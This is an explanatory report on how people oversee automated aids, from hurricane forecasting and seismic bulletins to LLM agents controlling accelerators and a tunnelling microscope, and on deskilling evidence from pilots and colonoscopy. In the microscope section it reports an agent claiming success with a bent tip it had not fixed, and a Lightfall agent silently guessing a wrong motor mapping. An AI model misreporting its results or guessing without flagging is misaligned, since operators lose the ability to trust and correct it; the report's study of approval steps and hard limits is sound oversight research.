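The official Atlantic track forecasts were more accurate than the five-year average at every range and beat the established consensus products, which combine several models. Google DeepMind's model was the only one to beat them, slightly, at 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts beat nearly all models, but DeepMind's did very well at 48 to 120 hours.

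The Atlantic forecasters did not achieve synergy at those shorter ranges, by the definition used for the laboratory experiments. They could see the DeepMind forecast when it was available, and would have done slightly better on average by copying it. That doesn't make their decisions unreasonable, because the model was new and had no track record in June 2025, its forecasts were missing for the first storms of the season, and nobody knew in advance that it would rank first.

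Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) adds verification data from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, for the season up to 6 September 2026. DeepMind's track forecasts were again more accurate than those of all other publicly available models and the official forecast, this time across the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific. The ranking could still change before the season ends, but forecasters now have a stronger reason to require good evidence before moving a track away from the model's.

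Forecasters seem to have added more to forecasts of a storm's strength, at least when it changed quickly. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that DeepMind also had the best intensity forecasts for most periods in 2025, with the official forecast second. Yet Cangialosi and colleagues found that official forecasts were better than model guidance at predicting *rapid intensification*, the sudden strengthening that can leave a coast with little time to prepare. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts had a higher detection rate and a higher critical success index (also called the threat score). Both results can hold because a model can have a smaller average error and still underpredict rare jumps in strength.

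On a single storm, official forecasts and a model's forecasts may differ little in accuracy. For Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, NOAA reports that the average error of the official five-day track forecasts was about half the recent average, and that DeepMind's was comparable or slightly better. Nobody knows how the forecasters would have done without the model. The official record covers the model alone and forecasters using it, but no longer forecasters working without it, so it can't show how much of the season's accuracy came from the new software.

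Emergency managers need forecasts that are consistent as well as accurate. If the forecast landfall jumps from one island to another every six hours, nobody can plan an evacuation. Cangialosi and colleagues therefore measure how much successive forecasts change, and the official forecasts for 2023 to 2025 were notably consistent at four and five days ahead. A forecaster who hesitates to follow every shift in a model may sometimes produce a forecast that is slightly less accurate but more usable.

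### Snellman's "meteorological cancer"

In 1977, Leonard Snellman of the US National Weather Service used the phrase "meteorological cancer" for forecasters' growing tendency to pass on computer guidance without practising meteorology themselves. He favoured a mix of human and machine work, but feared that forecasters who only passed on the guidance would no longer notice when it was badly wrong.

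In this report's terms, Snellman was warning about complacency and automation bias. His warning is hard to test by counting edits, because a forecaster who accepts a temperature after comparing it with the observations leaves the same record as one who accepts it without checking. And a forecaster who changes every number by half a degree may look engaged but add only noise.

The testbed is a better example of active acceptance. Some forecasters let the software maintain a storm's outline and used the time to study radar or write to emergency managers. In 2017 all six emergency managers rated the written discussion 10 out of 10 for importance to their decisions, and no other part of the forecast got that score from all six. A change in what forecasters do is therefore not necessarily the decline that Snellman feared. This evidence does not show whether years of such work weaken their ability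 to forecast unaided.

His warning is also more persuasive about rare failures than about average accuracy, because a forecaster who never edits good guidance will score well until that guidance fails.

### From automatic list to reviewed bulletin

Like forecasters, seismic analysts decide whether to keep or change machine output, but they make many small decisions about each event. The International Data Centre in Vienna receives data from a worldwide network built to detect nuclear tests. Explosions and earthquakes both send out waves that reach stations at different times. Software picks out possible arrivals at each station, then looks for groups of arrivals that a single event could have caused. It produces a series of event lists as more data come in.

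Mistakes arise easily at the second step. The network may record hundreds of unrelated arrivals in the same period, and a few will happen to fit a single time and place of origin. The software may then report an event that never occurred. It may also miss a real event because a station failed to register a weak wave, or because the software had already assigned one of the arrivals to another event.

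Analysts look at the waveforms and correct these mistakes. They move the marked time of an arrival, remove arrivals that do not belong to the event and add ones the software missed. The software then recalculates the location. Analysts discard events that the corrected arrivals do not support and search the remaining arrivals for events that the software missed. The result is the *Reviewed Event Bulletin*.

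Rejecting a false event is easier than adding a missing one, because the analyst only has to examine something already on the list rather than find an event among signals that have not been grouped together. The experiments on omission errors suggest that people will also reject false events more reliably than they add missing ones, although those experiments did not involve seismic analysts.

### When the bulletin is the answer key

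NET-VISA, a program developed for this network, instead groups arrivals using a statistical model of where events occur, how their waves travel and how likely each station is to detect them. It searches for the set of events that best explains all the arrivals. If a station should have detected a proposed event but recorded nothing, that counts as evidence against the event.

Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth reported in 2013 that NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events than the software then in use. If the old program had missed 30 of every 100 events in the analysts' bulletin, for example, the new one would have missed about 12. They also reported that NET-VISA found real events the analysts had missed. The 60% figure compares two programs and does not measure how much better or faster analysts become when they start from NET-VISA's list.

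The extra events also raise the same problem as the shifters' labels. If a program finds a real event that the analysts missed, a test against the bulletin counts it as a false alarm.

Scoring programs against the bulletin can also favour the old software, because analysts start from its list. Suppose the old program finds 70 of 100 real events. Analysts keep 97% of those but find only 70% of the other 30, so the bulletin contains about 68 events from the program's list and 21 that analysts added. Measured against the bulletin, the old program seems to have found 76% of events (68 of 89). A new program that also finds 70% of real events, but whose misses are unrelated to the old one's, would score only 70%, even though it is equally good.

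Weather forecasters can influence each other's forecasts in the same way, but the forecasts are checked against independent rain gauge readings, so it is possible to find out that a human edit made a forecast worse. When seismic results are checked against the reviewed bulletin, an analyst's edit always counts as correct, even if it wrongly deletes a small earthquake, because the bulletin includes that edit.

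In some places, seismologists can check analysts' corrections against independent records. A dense regional network records small earthquakes that the global network barely detects, and mines can supply the times and positions of their blasts. Such records could show how often analysts delete real events and how often they add events that the software missed. They are least likely to exist for remote ocean events, where the global network is the only source of data. A second team of analysts could also review a sample of raw data without seeing any automatic event list. Their bulletin would contain mistakes too, but the software being tested would not have influenced them.

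## How do operators work with software that proposes or carries out changes to an instrument?

An operator who accepts a proposed setting changes the instrument itself, so a mistake can waste beam time or damage equipment. Forecasters and seismic analysts, by contrast, edit descriptions of events they cannot influence. Some software proposes one setting at a time, while newer programs write and run whole procedures. In both cases the operator has to judge a change before seeing its effects, so they need to know how the instrument responds.

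### Tuning a laser with 27 parameters

Operators in the accelerator control room at LCLS work shifts of 8 to 12 hours. For each experiment, they set the photon energy, pulse length and brightness of the X-ray beam. The first two have target values that a trained operator can reach fairly easily. Brightness has no fixed target, and the best settings for it change as components drift. *Network Models of Expertise in the Complex Task of Operating Particle Accelerators* (Rahman, Shtalenkova and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 parameters that operators commonly adjust to raise brightness.

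There are about $10^{28}$ orders in which to adjust 27 parameters once each, so nobody can search for the best one. Operators aim for a brightness that is good enough, given past performance and the time available. They adjust some parameters by trial and error and reuse solutions that worked on similar problems.

To find out how this changes with experience, Rahman and colleagues analysed the control room's electronic log, which gained about 350,000 entries from 2009 to 2022. They removed automatic, duplicate and very short entries, then kept only those worded similarly to a tuning guide written by expert operators. This left 2,088 entries by 67 operators. They grouped the entries by whether the writer had up to one year of experience at the time, one to four years, or more than four. For each group, they drew a network that linked two parameters whenever the same entry mentioned both.

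In all three groups, the parameters formed nearly the same three clusters: steering the beam, setting its energy and compression, and everything else. The groups differed more in the links between clusters. The average link between clusters was 27% as strong as the average link within a cluster for novices, 31% for the intermediate group and 43% for experts.

In *Reversing the Lens* (Rahman, Mishra and Hu, 2025), novices' strongest link joined two neighbouring adjustments at the undulator, the row of magnets that makes the electrons emit X-rays. For experts, it joined one of those adjustments to the compression of the electron bunches, more than a mile away. The experts' link makes physical sense because changing the compression alters how the beam enters the undulator, and the operator then has to correct for it. The networks of links changed more between the novice and intermediate stages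 than between intermediate and expert.

The network analysis does not establish that experts put their subtasks in a more efficient order, although Sundermier (2025) makes that claim in *Humans in the loop*, an article published by SLAC. The links in the network have no direction, so they don't record which adjustment came first, and Rahman and colleagues did not compare the entries with the brightness operators achieved. Novices may also mention a parameter more often because they log more of what they do, and experts guide what novices write. The SLAC team has since recorded operators' screens, actions and machine data during tuning sessions and asked them afterwards to explain their decisions, which should give a better picture of strategy.

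The links still suggest how an experienced operator could help when software does the tuning. If a program changed the compression but not the undulator, an expert would probably expect problems downstream, while a novice might not notice the omission.

### Letting a model choose the next trial

Edelen (2022) describes tuning research at SLAC as starting with methods that need few measurements on a new system and later adding methods that need more data. Bayesian optimisation is useful when each measurement takes a lot of time or resources. It builds a statistical model of the machine from the trials so far and uses the model to choose the next trial.

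The software first fits the model to past trials. For every untried setting, the model gives a predicted brightness $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$, which is small near earlier trials and large far from them. The software then scores candidate settings. A common score is the *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far, $f_{\text{best}}$, with a failure counted as zero:

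$$\text{EI} = (\mu - f_{\text{best}})\,\Phi(Z) + \sigma\,\phi(Z), \qquad Z = \frac{\mu - f_{\text{best}}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\phi$ is the height of the bell curve. The software tries the setting with the highest score, adds the result to its data, refits the model and repeats.

Suppose the best pulse energy so far is 2.0 millijoules. The model predicts 2.1 for setting A, with an uncertainty of 0.1, and 1.9 for setting B, with an uncertainty of 0.5.

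| | Predicted energy | Chance of beating 2.0 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 2.1 ± 0.1 | 84% | 0.11 |
| Setting B | 1.9 ± 0.5 | 42% | 0.15 |

The software chooses B because it could turn out much better than the best setting already found, although it will probably turn out worse. If B yields only 1.6, the model lowers its predictions for similar settings and its uncertainty about them falls, so the software will probably try A next.

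An operator who doesn't know this may take a sensible proposal for a mistake. If the operator vetoes every trial that the model expects to dim the beam, the software can only try settings close to the best known one and may never find a better one further away. But the operator may also have good reason to object, because the formula gives a failed trial a value of zero, whereas a visiting team in the middle of a measurement loses data when the beam dims.

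### Where a person can steer

Before the software starts searching for good settings, a person can tell it where they probably lie. During the search, the person can choose among several candidates or veto a trial. Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications*, tested initial guidance and choice among candidates on laser fusion, in which lasers compress and heat a fuel pellet.

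In this problem, five parameters control the shape of the laser pulse, which strongly affects the energy released. Teams typically fire only 5 to 10 shots a day, on a few days a year. The researchers therefore trained their model on simulations of related problems so it could adapt to a new one after very few shots.

Two physicists then spent about an hour comparing 100 pairs of settings and saying which of each pair was more likely to do well. All of the settings came from ranges that experts considered promising. The software used the answers to build a second model that represented the physicists' preferences. In each round it proposed one candidate based on the data alone and another that also took the preferences into account. It showed how much each parameter had contributed to the scores, and two experts chose which candidate to try.

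With input from physicists, the software reached the best setting in four trials, compared with nine for the other methods. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues call this a 44% improvement in efficiency, but four trials is 56% fewer than nine. One of the other methods used a similar model without human input, so the physicists' input probably explains some of the improvement.

The researchers ran this test on a fusion simulator, not a real laser, and changed some of the simulator's physics to imitate the gap between simulations and reality. They repeated the test only five times. The results are encouraging evidence that expert opinion can reduce the number of trials needed, but a real facility may differ from the simulator in ways that make both the model and the physicists wrong.

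The experts could also be wrong, so the software gives their preferences less weight in each round. If the two models are equally uncertain about a setting, the weight on the preference model in round $t$ is

$$w = \frac{1}{2 + 0.1\,t^2}$$

That is 48% in the first round, 28% in the fourth and 8% in the tenth. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues call this a "no-harm guarantee", because bad preferences eventually lose all influence. The guarantee is weak when few shots are available, because a team with ten shots would use several of them while the preferences still had considerable weight.

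Researchers used simulated experts to measure how bad guidance affects the software. When the experts' preferences came from the worst region of the search space, the software did worse than with good guidance, but in most tasks it still matched a leading method that takes no human input. Results were usually better when the experts picked the better setting in 75% of pairs than when they picked at random, so an expert's opinion can be useful even when it is wrong fairly often.

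The choice between two candidates has its own safeguard, because one candidate always comes from the data alone and the two become more alike as the preferences lose weight. The experiment did not test an unrestricted veto, which has no such safeguard.

Wan-Lin Hu's group, which studies the LCLS operators, also wants AI tools that immediately show operators a few of the best options, according to Symmetry's *AI for control rooms*. Much of the work remains manual, and SLAC (2026) notes in the programme of a July 2026 meeting that delivering a stable beam at LCLS still depends on skilled operators' time. At the same meeting, *Practical Requirements for AI in Accelerator Operations* (Ripman, 2026) covered the operators' early experience with AI tools and the important obstacles to wider use.

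### From a request to a magnet scan

Tuning software chooses values for parameters that someone has already listed. An LLM agent also has to work out which parameters a request refers to and what to do with them. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* describes, from start to finish, one job done by the Accelerator Assistant, the agent at the Advanced Light Source.

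The job involved insertion devices, magnets with an adjustable gap that affects both the light a beamline receives and the electron beam. The user asked the agent to find the smallest and largest gap of every device over the past three days, then write a script that would move each device from its largest gap to its smallest and back while measuring the vertical size of the beam. The user specified 30 points, a five-second wait after each move and five measurements at each point. A plot of the results would show whether the beam size at a given gap depended on the direction of movement, an effect called hysteresis.

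The agent first condensed the request into a clear task and selected the tools it needed. Before using any of them, it wrote a complete plan to turn "the last three days" into dates, identify the right control channels, retrieve the old gap values, find the extremes, run the scan and plot the results. To identify the channels, it searched a database of about 10,000 key variables for the ones the user meant by phrases such as "beam size".

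The agent wrote the code in three stages. A language model first outlined what the script should achieve, then specified the form of the results, and finally wrote the program. Other software checked the code. The facility has configured the system so that an operator must approve anything that writes to the control system, but the agent can analyse archived data without permission. The approved script took about an hour to move the magnets and record the beam size. The measurements showed no significant hysteresis, as the researchers had expected.

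The operator can inspect the plan and the code before approving the scan, and can review a notebook, logs and plots afterwards. This is much more than an ordinary alarm provides. But to check the scan properly, the operator has to follow a program they did not write and confirm that each channel name refers to the intended device.

The paper reports that preparation time fell by two orders of magnitude, even for an expert. This is an estimate for one task, and the paper reports no timed comparison. The researchers say that writing and debugging such a script by hand would typically take several hours, and that the agent reduced this to a few minutes. If it went from four hours to four minutes, for example, preparation would be 60 times faster. The scan takes an hour either way, so the whole job would go from about five hours to just over one. If the operator also spent half an hour checking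 the code, preparation would be only about seven times faster. That is still a large saving, but much of the reported speedup depends on approving the script quickly.

The plots could also reassure an operator too easily. If the script had recorded a channel that the magnets don't affect, the plots would still have shown no hysteresis. There is no sign that this happened, but an operator has little reason to check a result that matches expectations.

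### Limits that the agent cannot change

The Advanced Photon Source (APS), a synchrotron in Illinois, uses agents on its beamlines and accelerator. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, recommend treating an agent as "a fallible operator". Because the model may misinterpret a written instruction not to move a motor too far, they want the equipment or control system to enforce limits on movement, speed and exposure, whichever program sends the command. They also recommend a gateway that lets an agent read selected channels but write only to the few it needs.

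In addition to these limits, a person also confirms actions that are consequential or hard to undo. Du and colleagues put this approval step in the software that runs the agent, where the operator works. They deliberately left it out of the server that passes the agent's commands to a beamline, because separate rules in every server would be inconsistent and the operator couldn't see them. But if a facility connects an agent program that lacks an approval step, the agent can move hardware without anyone reviewing the command.

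The beamline's control software runs one operation at a time, so it rejects an agent's attempt to move a motor during a scan. But the software cannot detect a command that bypasses it, such as one an operator sends directly to the motor.

A beamline can isolate its own instrument, but every beamline depends on the same accelerator. The APS therefore gives agents mostly read-only access to the accelerator and restricts writes to approved channels and ranges. While searching for the cause of an unwanted 60 Hz beam motion, an agent collected fast readings from the magnet power supplies and found one that was much noisier than the others. Staff have scheduled it for inspection. If the agent is wrong, the facility will lose the time spent on the inspection but won't lose any beam.

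Agents at the APS can also run an existing routine that measures beam quality in the injector. The agent chooses the configuration, starts the scan and returns the results, but it does not write the scan procedure. A reviewer has to check a few settings, whereas the operator at the Advanced Light Source had to check a new script. Limiting what the agent can write reduces how much the operator has to understand before approving a job.

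Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues (2026), in *Lightfall*, describe a control platform that the Advanced Light Source is testing at one of its beamlines. Its agent asks a yes-or-no question before moving a motor further than a set distance or aborting a measurement plan. In one session, a scientist asked it to scan two motors over a range of 0 to 5. The agent started a program that would measure ten scattered points and then use a statistical model to choose the rest, much as in Bayesian optimisation. The scientist had set the range, but nobody reviewed each position within it.

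The Lightfall agent can also build new control panels. A scientist wanted one for transferring samples into the main chamber and named the necessary motors in ordinary language. The agent proposed a device for each name. It marked one match as uncertain but got another wrong without warning. The scientist corrected both only after the agent had built the panel, so until then a control labelled for one motor was connected to a different device.

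Pandolfi and colleagues regard such problems as gaps in the request that a human developer would also have had to ask about. That is fair for the match the agent flagged, but the agent guessed at the other, where an unsure developer would have asked. Their evidence comes from roughly 10 to 20 requests in informal sessions, with a developer present to step in, so it doesn't show how often scientists working alone would notice such errors.

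### A bent tip and a jammed motor

In these examples, the control system could report the state of the equipment reasonably well. A scanning tunnelling microscope is harder to supervise. It maps a surface by moving a sharp metal tip across it and measuring the tiny current between them. The image depends on the arrangement of atoms at the end of the tip, which nobody can see directly. If the image is blurred or doubled, the operator reshapes the tip by pressing it into the surface or applying a voltage pulse, but either method can also make the tip worse.

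Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, taught LLM agents to produce a usable microscope tip. At first the agent had to ask permission before acting, and the operator corrected its mistakes. In one training run, the agent approached a setting gradually, which made each contact with the surface last far longer than it had planned. Later, agents worked without human messages until their final report. Two leading models each produced a usable tip, one in about 71 minutes and the other in 116, and a human expert confirmed the results from the images. A less capable model failed with the same prompt as one of the two.

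The agents did worse with faults they had not learned about. The operator deliberately bent a tip and installed it without telling the agent. The agent reported seeing the atomic lattice, but the operator rejected the report. The agent then detected current spikes over a completely smooth area and suggested that the tip had a second sharp point. It tried every available procedure and stopped without identifying that the tip was bent.

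The operator took over and could not get a fully resolved image from the bent tip either. Cheng and colleagues also caution that the available measurements may not have been enough to identify the bend. The agent's failure is therefore weak evidence that it reasons worse than a person, but better evidence that a capable agent can report success when it has failed and that the operator needs to look at the image as well as the report.

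In another run, with a straight tip, the agent worked for 222 minutes without finding a clean area and recommended replacing or mechanically reshaping the tip. The operator instead rotated the sample holder by hand to expose a new area. The agent then succeeded in 29 minutes, with only one mild attempt to reshape the tip. The tip had probably been almost good enough already, so replacing it as the agent advised would have been unnecessary.

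The third problem was a jam in the motor that moves the tip over longer distances. Not yet told about the jam, the agent guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal and onto the surrounding glue, so it ordered longer moves. It later recognised that the number of steps it had ordered did not measure how far the tip had gone. The operator then disclosed the jam and raised the motor's voltage. The agent ordered three more moves of 2,000 steps each, which together shifted the tip by only about 6.5 nanometres. It eventually delivered a usable tip.

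Pandolfi and colleagues reach a similar view of their own agent. They think it can easily handle routine operations but is less able to diagnose ambiguous faults, the task a crew would most like help with.

### What approval adds

Operators sometimes catch an agent's mistakes, but these reports don't show how often. Measuring this would require knowing how many plans were wrong, including the ones nobody noticed. The papers on the Accelerator Assistant and the APS agents don't give that number. Pandolfi and colleagues offer qualitative observations, and the microscope operator's corrections are individual cases.

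Experiments on other aids suggest that operators would miss many errors in an agent's plans, although applying those results to agents is an inference. If the plans are mostly correct, an operator who approves them is monitoring for rare errors, which people in the flight and capsule simulations often missed even when the evidence was available. An operator can also move on at once after approving a plan, but has to read code or look up channel names if they doubt it.

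As with rare instrument faults, operators would not quickly discover the problem through experience. Suppose 2% of an agent's plans are wrong and an operator reviews five per shift. The operator would review one wrong plan every ten shifts on average, and a facility would need about 1,000 reviews to collect 20 wrong plans.

Operators may check plans better than the simulation results suggest, especially short plans for jobs they know well. Unlike watching a gauge, approving a plan calls for attention at a particular moment, and the person who made the request knows what the plan should contain.

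Du et al. and Pandolfi et al. argue that safety should not depend on approval at all. In Lightfall, device controllers and independent safety systems reject dangerous commands from any source, including a person. If those limits work, an operator who approves a bad plan may waste an hour but should not destroy a detector or injure anyone, so a facility can tolerate some careless approvals.

This is convincing for commands that are dangerous in themselves, but less so for permitted commands that are wrong. Checking a motor's limits cannot reveal that the scientist meant a different motor, and a scan can stay within every limit and still measure the wrong thing. At the Advanced Light Source, an incorrect magnet setting can interrupt the beam for at least half an hour and disrupt dozens of experiments.

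The value of approval therefore depends on whether operators catch the errors that the limits let through. In a hypothetical example, an agent writes 1,000 plans and 20 are wrong. The limits stop the 12 that exceed them, which leaves operators to catch the eight that are within the limits but use the wrong device or measurement.

| Type of error | Wrong plans | Operator would catch | Limits would stop | Neither would catch |
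|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds a limit | 12 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Within limits but wrong | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 12 | 7 |

The operator catches ten errors, half of the total, but the control system would have stopped nine of them anyway, so approval prevents only one additional error in 1,000 plans. An operator who caught only five errors, all of them within the control system's limits, would prevent five additional errors. As with the two observers discussed earlier, the person adds most by making different mistakes from the machine.

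Here too, operators can contribute facts that the software lacks, such as that a colleague has disconnected a motor. These facts change from day to day, so a plan approved yesterday may not be acceptable today. For this reason, Du and colleagues insist that an agent must not treat a remembered approval as permission for a later action.

Operators cannot judge some actions in advance, however much they know. In one of the successful microscope runs, the agent applied two identical voltage pulses. The first made the tip worse and the second sharpened it. Asking the operator to approve each pulse could have prevented an excessive voltage, but the operator could not have known which pulse would help. The operator's clearest contribution came after the agent had acted, when they rejected the claim of success for the bent tip.

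## Does long use of a decision aid weaken the operator's own skill?

Operators must know how an instrument behaves to catch a bad plan or a wrong diagnosis, and they learn much of this by running it. Software that runs the instrument for them could therefore weaken the knowledge they need to check the software's work. The evidence comes mainly from process plants, cockpits and colonoscopy clinics, and the clinical results conflict. No published study appears to have measured instrument operators' unaided skill before and after they started using an aid.

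### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. By then something is probably wrong with the process, so taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation. But the operator has had less practice, because the machine has been doing the ordinary work.

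Experienced process operators change a setting with few actions and the process moves smoothly to its new level, while inexperienced ones overshoot and make it swing around the target. An experienced operator who has only watched the process for years may become inexperienced again. If the process then responds oddly to a correction, they cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault or their own clumsy control.

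Operators' knowledge suffers as well as their technique. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching can't replace that experience. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on skills their operators had acquired under manual control, which later generations would not have. Frequent failures at least keep operators in practice, so those who work with the most successful automation may need the most training.

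This was an argument rather than an experiment, and it combined several effects that later researchers have had to separate. Snellman had given a similar warning about weather forecasters six years earlier.

### Skill, awareness and vigilance

Researchers call an operator's difficulty in taking over from automation the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Suppose tuning software at an X-ray laser stops working during a shift and the beam dims. The operator may have forgotten how to tune by hand, may remember how but not know what the software changed in the past hour, or may not have noticed that the beam dimmed.

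| Effect | How quickly it develops | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Usually months or years without practice | Practice |
| Lost awareness of the current state | Minutes or hours without control | Time to review what has happened |
| Lower vigilance | About half an hour of watching | A break, or an alarm |

Bainbridge takes the half-hour figure from laboratory studies of people watching for rare events. She also notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Even a skilled operator doesn't have that time when they have to take over suddenly.

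In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris showed that people can lose awareness of a situation when automation helps them decide. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, which then failed. Those who had understood the situation less well while the system was working took longer to decide without it. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to the change from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one. The experiment was too short for participants to lose a long-established skill, so slow decisions after an aid fails don't by themselves prove that an operator has lost skill.

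### The price of more automation

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments and ranked automation by degree. The degree is higher when the machine performs a later function, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information, or when it leaves the person less say. As the degree rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely to appear once the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action.

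In the first AutoCAMS experiment described earlier, participants also had difficulty returning to manual work only after using the most automated aid, which carried out the repair once they approved it. On an instrument, the equivalent step up in automation is from an aid that gives a diagnosis to one that recommends a setting or produces a finished plan.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails. Let $g$ be the time it saves on each job when it works and $c$ the extra time lost on each job when it fails. It saves time overall if the share of jobs on which it fails is below

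$$f = \frac{g}{g + c}$$

Suppose software saves 10 minutes on each successful job but loses three hours on each failure. It saves time overall if it fails on fewer than about 5.3% of jobs. If a more automated version saves 15 minutes but leaves the operator so badly informed that each failure loses ten hours, the limit falls to about 2.4%. In this invented example, the software that does more has to be more reliable to save any time overall, and the same may be true of real software.

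The meta-analysis summarised results by their statistical significance, so it gives no general estimate of $c$. Laboratory experiments are usually too short to show skills fading over years, and are better evidence about awareness and vigilance.

### Pilots keep their hands but lose the thread

Airline pilots have used automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control skills were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised them. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, including keeping track of position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

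Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks. Staying mentally engaged may preserve the skill, or pilots who find the tasks hard may also be the ones whose minds wander. The researchers had no measurements of the same pilots from before they used automation to help distinguish these explanations.

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) reports less reassuring results for manual control. Airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator, and those with less recent practice flew it less precisely. The two findings are compatible, because a pilot can still land safely while following the approach path less exactly. This study also compared different pilots instead of following the same ones over time.

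The cognitive results matter more for instruments. A crew tuning an accelerator needs little manual dexterity, but it needs to know what state the machine is in, which adjustment to make next and which reading to doubt. These abilities resemble the ones the 747 pilots had retained less well.

### Nineteen doctors in Poland

The most widely discussed evidence of deskilling comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies at four Polish clinics. They move a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The usual measure of their performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

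Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used existing records to compare colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. The clinics installed the software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others as part of a randomised trial. The comparison left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the software arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

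| Period | AI during the examination | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell in all four clinics, and a decline remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

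The study's design cannot establish that AI caused the decline. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Rosenbluth points out in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that doctors may have paid less attention to each examination because they were doing nearly twice as many.

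The mix of patients also changed. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower detection, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should raise it. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the adjustment could not fully account for changes in who was examined.

The detection rate depends on how many patients have adenomas and how many of those patients doctors identify. If 40% of patients had one, a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% would mean doctors went from identifying 71% of affected patients to 56%. The same fall would occur with no loss of skill if the share of affected patients dropped from 40% to about 32%. That would be a large change in three months, but a smaller one could explain part of the decline.

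The result with AI also points to a possible cause other than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points, but these doctors detected no more with AI than they had before it was introduced. A busier clinic or healthier patients would lower detection both with and without AI. Deskilling could also do this, since the doctor still has to bring each part of the bowel into view before the software can mark anything.

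The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two thirds of the overall decline. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that clinics with unusually high rates at the start may have returned to more typical ones. With so few doctors, one or two who performed poorly over the winter could also change the result a great deal.

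Even if AI did cause the decline, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience and still performed almost half of their examinations without AI. Lower vigilance is a more plausible explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the software. They cite one experiment in which AI reduced eye movements during colonoscopy and another in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support. If so, the doctors could still have found the adenomas but were looking less carefully.

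van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". In their view, doctors who practise spotting growths less may put more effort into other parts of the examination, and this becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the abilities needed when the AI is absent or wrong. That is reasonable, but the Polish study did not measure whether anything else improved. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to find out whether the effect is genuine.

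### Norway and Japan disagree

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied this question prospectively in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it and after they stopped. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

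| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was available to them. Detection did not differ significantly between the first and last phases in either group, so the researchers found neither deskilling nor lasting improvement.

The experienced doctors are the better comparison with those in Poland. The age of their patients and the number with inflammatory bowel disease changed little. The confidence interval for the change after AI runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a six-point fall is unlikely but a smaller one is still possible. The outcome also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, which a less attentive doctor may be more likely to miss.

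The result for inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret. In the last phase their patients were older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes would tend to raise detection and could hide a loss of skill, and the published comparison does not appear to adjust for them. Three of the seven doctors performed only 56 examinations between them in that phase. The study also had no group that trained without AI, so nobody knows how much these doctors would have improved by then without it.

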